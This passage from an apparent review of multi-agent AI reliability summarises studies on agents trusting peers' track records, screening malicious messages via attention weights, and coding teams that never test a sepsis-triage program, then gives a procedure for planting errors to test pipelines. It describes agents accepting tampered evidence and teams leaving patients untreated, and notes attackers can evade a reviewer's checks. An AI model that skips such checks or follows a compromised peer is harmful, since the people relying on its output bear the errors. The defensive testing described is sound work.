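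Sonnet readily bought tests but usually passed up chances to learn from ordinary work. In one task, an agent could reserve the routes suggested by two advisers or rely on one adviser's route. Reserving both cost slightly less at first (1.837 against 1.860), but showed only whether at least one route had worked. Relying on one adviser showed whether that adviser was any good, which lowered the expected total cost from 9.28 to 8.68. In 15 scenarios, the cheapest first step was a mistake for similar reasons, and Sonnet took it in 14 of them. Seven of the tasks had a matching version in which the information came from a paid audit, and Sonnet bought the audit in all seven, so a tester who counted only audits would miss its failure to learn from ordinary work.

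In 24 of the scenarios, Chu and Huang also told the models the exact odds that the partner was in each hidden state. Among decisions with the same history, Luna corrected four of its six errors but got three decisions wrong that it had previously got right. Haiku corrected six of its eight errors and made five new ones. Stating the odds may have confused the models in some cases, but each model played each scenario only once per condition, so some of the new errors may be due to chance.

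### Agents that ignore a colleague's record

Outside benchmarks, agents rarely get instructions on what a peer's track record implies for the next task. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) studied whether models use such a record when the prompt includes it without explanation. They gave small models five past rounds of answers from two peers, one always right and the other always wrong, followed by both peers' answers to a new question. They trained the models by rewarding correct final answers.

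They then changed the peers at test time. In the "flip" test, the peer with the perfect record gave a wrong answer and the other peer gave the right one, so an agent that relied on the record should do badly. In the "all wrong" test, both peers were wrong. These are the results for Qwen 2.5-3B on a set of maths problems.

| Peers at test time | Accuracy, peers give answers only | Accuracy, peers also give reasoning |
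|---|---|---|
| As in training | 73.0% | 86.5% |
| Flip | 62.2% | 81.1% |
| All wrong | 5.4% | 48.7% |

The flip lowered accuracy only slightly, so the model's choices depended mostly on the current answers and little on which peer gave them. Yet the model relied heavily on the peers as a group. The same model solved 64.9% of the problems when trained without peers, but accuracy fell to 5.4% when both peers gave wrong answers. The training may have caused much of this reliance, since one of the two peers had always been right and the model had only needed to choose between them.

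The proposed remedy splits the task into two steps. The model first sees only the history and writes a short profile of each peer. It then sees the new question, the peers' answers and its own profiles, but not the history. In one version, training also rewards the model for naming the most reliable peer. Zhou, Song and colleagues tested this with four peers, three of which gave plausible wrong answers. On 40 difficult science questions, accuracy rose from 47.5% to 67.5% for Qwen 3-4B and from 90% to 100% for Gemini 3 Pro, which had no extra training. With so few questions, each one is worth 2.5 percentage points. When the peers were ordinary cooperative models, the gains were smaller, and Gemini 3 Flash sometimes did worse.

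The remedy also creates a new weakness. In the flip test, Gemini 3 Flash's performance now fell by more than 40%, because the model had learned to follow the peer with the good record. Zhou, Song and colleagues acknowledge that a once-reliable peer may fail or come under an attacker's control. In a pipeline, an ordinary software update can also make a component less reliable while leaving its good record in place.

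### Judging the message instead of the sender

A pipeline can also screen each message for faults. *To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) did this using a model's attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next step. A model computes these weights in many separate "heads". Some heads gave more weight to faulty messages, and the pattern depended on the fault. The researchers trained six simple classifiers on these patterns, for factual accuracy, logical consistency, relevance, bias, clarity and quality of language.

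In simulated teams under attack, the method caught 77% to 90% of malicious messages. It flagged 7% to 10% of messages in runs without an attack. Asking a model to rate the messages caught only 50% to 68%, with a similar rate of false alarms. So a model's internal activity can distinguish messages that its written ratings don't. However, a second model with access to web search settled uncertain questions of fact, so attention was responsible for only part of the result.

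He and colleagues also kept a record for each agent and removed any agent with violations in more than 80% of its messages over 20 queries. This removed every attacker and no honest agents. But an ordinary component that makes occasional mistakes would never reach 80%. Suppose it is wrong in 50 of 1,000 messages, and the screen catches 83% of errors and wrongly flags 8% of good messages. The screen would raise about 42 correct alarms and 76 false ones. Whether to act on an alarm depends on the same comparison of fees and losses as before.

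Screening itself lowers accuracy in clean runs. He et al. report a loss of less than 2%, but in their figures the error rate of one fully connected team rises from 28.7% to 32.8%.

### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

The agents so far had to decide whether to check a partner, but an agent in a larger team may never consider checking. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of a manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions asked it to catch 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because catching 95% means treating at least 27 of the 28 septic patients in the test set of 100, which already brings the average to $1,445.

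The teams' programs usually missed more cases than the single agent's. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 or less for two other models. On a second task, a news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, so a good result on one task doesn't reliably predict a good result on another.

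Another model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had run the finished program on real data, whether any had noticed patients going untreated, and whether any had tried to fix the problem. All three happened less often in teams. Across all five models, the share of cases caught was 24.1 points higher for single agents than for teams. Adjusting for the three behaviours cut the gap to 3.9 points. This fits Srinivasan and colleagues' explanation that responsibility spreads so thinly in a team that nobody takes it, but it isn't proof, because they observed which agents tested the program rather than assigning testing at random. On the recommender, the same behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap, and that share was not statistically significant.

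Adding reviewers didn't reliably help, even reviewers instructed to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable fix was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the finished program, with permission to edit any file, and to have the manager write a safety document for everyone. On the sepsis task, these teams caught 31.8 points more of the cases than ordinary teams did.

These results complicate the use of checking as a measure of trust. A coder who never runs the whole program is relying on seven colleagues, but may have formed no view of any of them. A tester could investigate this by giving some of the coders a bad record. If the number of checks stays the same, trust does not explain why there were so few.

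### Planting errors in an assembled pipeline

The surest way to learn what a pipeline relies on is to plant known errors in it and see where they stop spreading. The procedure below draws on several recent studies that did this.

1. **List the hand-offs.** For each one, write down who produces the output, who uses it, what a check would cost and what an uncaught error would cost. Include any input that several components share. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, gave teams of Qwen models false information while they answered questions. Accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points when the error was in the shared input, but by only about 2 to 4 when a single agent received it.
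2. **Plant errors at set rates, and run each task clean as well.** The errors should look normal. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) uses values that are wrong but in a valid format, and compares each run with a clean run of the same task. Some errors should be omissions. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, tampered with messages between agents in more than 15,000 runs. When part of a message was missing and the task failed, 76.2% of the failures came without any immediate warning, compared with 20.7% for all types of fault. It is best to use more than one rate, since an agent that meets an error in every fifth message has good reason to check more than it would in ordinary use.
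3. **Record what happens at every hand-off.** An agent may catch an error, accept it or notice it and pass it on anyway. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and found that an error came to light in a third of them, but that the response never removed it. The final result can hide all this. In one set of runs by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, every task succeeded, although an agent had accepted bad evidence in 97.2% of them. Because the tester knows what the planted error was, a script can often do the scoring. *AgentCheck* (2026), a tool for planting faults in the results that agents get from their tools, uses a model as judge to decide how often errors spread, and treats the answer as an upper limit because the judge may see errors that aren't there.
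4. **Swap one part at a time.** Change the model, the prompt, the memory or the label on the source, and rerun the same tasks with the same errors. The layout of the team counts as a part too. Adding a second route for the evidence rescued 19% to 27% of failed runs in *When Messages Go Wrong*, while changing the model rescued less than 5%. Many of those faults removed information altogether, and no model can use evidence that never arrives, so the choice of model may matter more when the information is present but wrong.
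5. **Repeat after every update**, including updates to components that passed last time.

Yu and colleagues suggest about 100 measurements for each agent. Their estimates varied about a fifth as much with 100 measurements as with five. This matches the improvement expected from ordinary sampling error, since √(5/100) is about 0.22, so a tester can use the standard formula to work out how many measurements a different level of precision requires.

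They also disabled one agent at a time and tested two ways of locating the fault. Choosing the agent whose output had changed the most was correct 43% of the time. An agent's output may change a lot only because its input did, and a method that first subtracted the changes inherited from earlier agents was correct 77% of the time.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A reviewer receives 500 patches from each of two coders. The tester has planted errors in 10 of coder A's patches and 100 of coder B's, and the reviewer has seen records showing these same error rates, 2% for A and 20% for B. A check costs 1 and always finds the error, and a missed error costs 20. As before, checking is worthwhile when the error rate is above 5%, so the reviewer should check all of B's patches and none of A's. The total cost would be 700, with 500 for the checks and 200 for A's ten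 missed errors.

The reviewer actually checks 100 of A's patches and 300 of B's, chosen at random within each group. It catches 2 of A's errors and 60 of B's, and accepts the other 48:

$$\underbrace{100 + 300}_{\text{fees}} + \underbrace{48 \times 20}_{\text{missed errors}} = 1{,}360$$

The reviewer responds to the records, since it checks B three times as often as A. But checking every patch would have cost only 1,000. The tester now changes one part at a time.

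| Change | Checks of A | Checks of B | Errors missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 300 | 48 | 1,360 |
| Records removed | 200 | 200 | 66 | 1,720 |
| B introduced as a senior engineer | 100 | 200 | 68 | 1,660 |
| Different model as reviewer | 100 | 350 | 38 | 1,210 |
| Prompt states the cost of a check and of an error | 50 | 450 | 19 | 880 |

Removing the records makes the reviewer treat the coders alike, so it had been using the records. The job title is a problem because it reduces checks of B by a third even though B's work is no better. Changing the model helps a little, but stating the costs helps much more. The original reviewer apparently identified the worse coder but gave the difference the wrong weight. The tester would still need to try several wordings of the new prompt before adopting it.

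### What a pass covers

If the improved reviewer later catches all 100 planted errors, its true miss rate could still be about 3%, the 95% upper confidence limit for no misses in 100 attempts. If one in five of B's patches contains an error, up to 0.6% of B's patches could contain an error that the reviewer misses. With a loss of 20 per missed error, the average loss is up to 0.12 per patch, and a user can decide whether that is acceptable.

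The user can rely on that figure only for the version tested, with the same prompts and partners, and for errors like the planted ones. Real errors may be harder to spot. A coder and a reviewer that run on the same model may also miss the same kinds of error, and a test with errors written by hand wouldn't reveal this. An attacker who knows what the reviewer looks for can write something it doesn't look for. A simple script that checked every patch from B could also pass, just as the tally program met Chen's criteria for trust.
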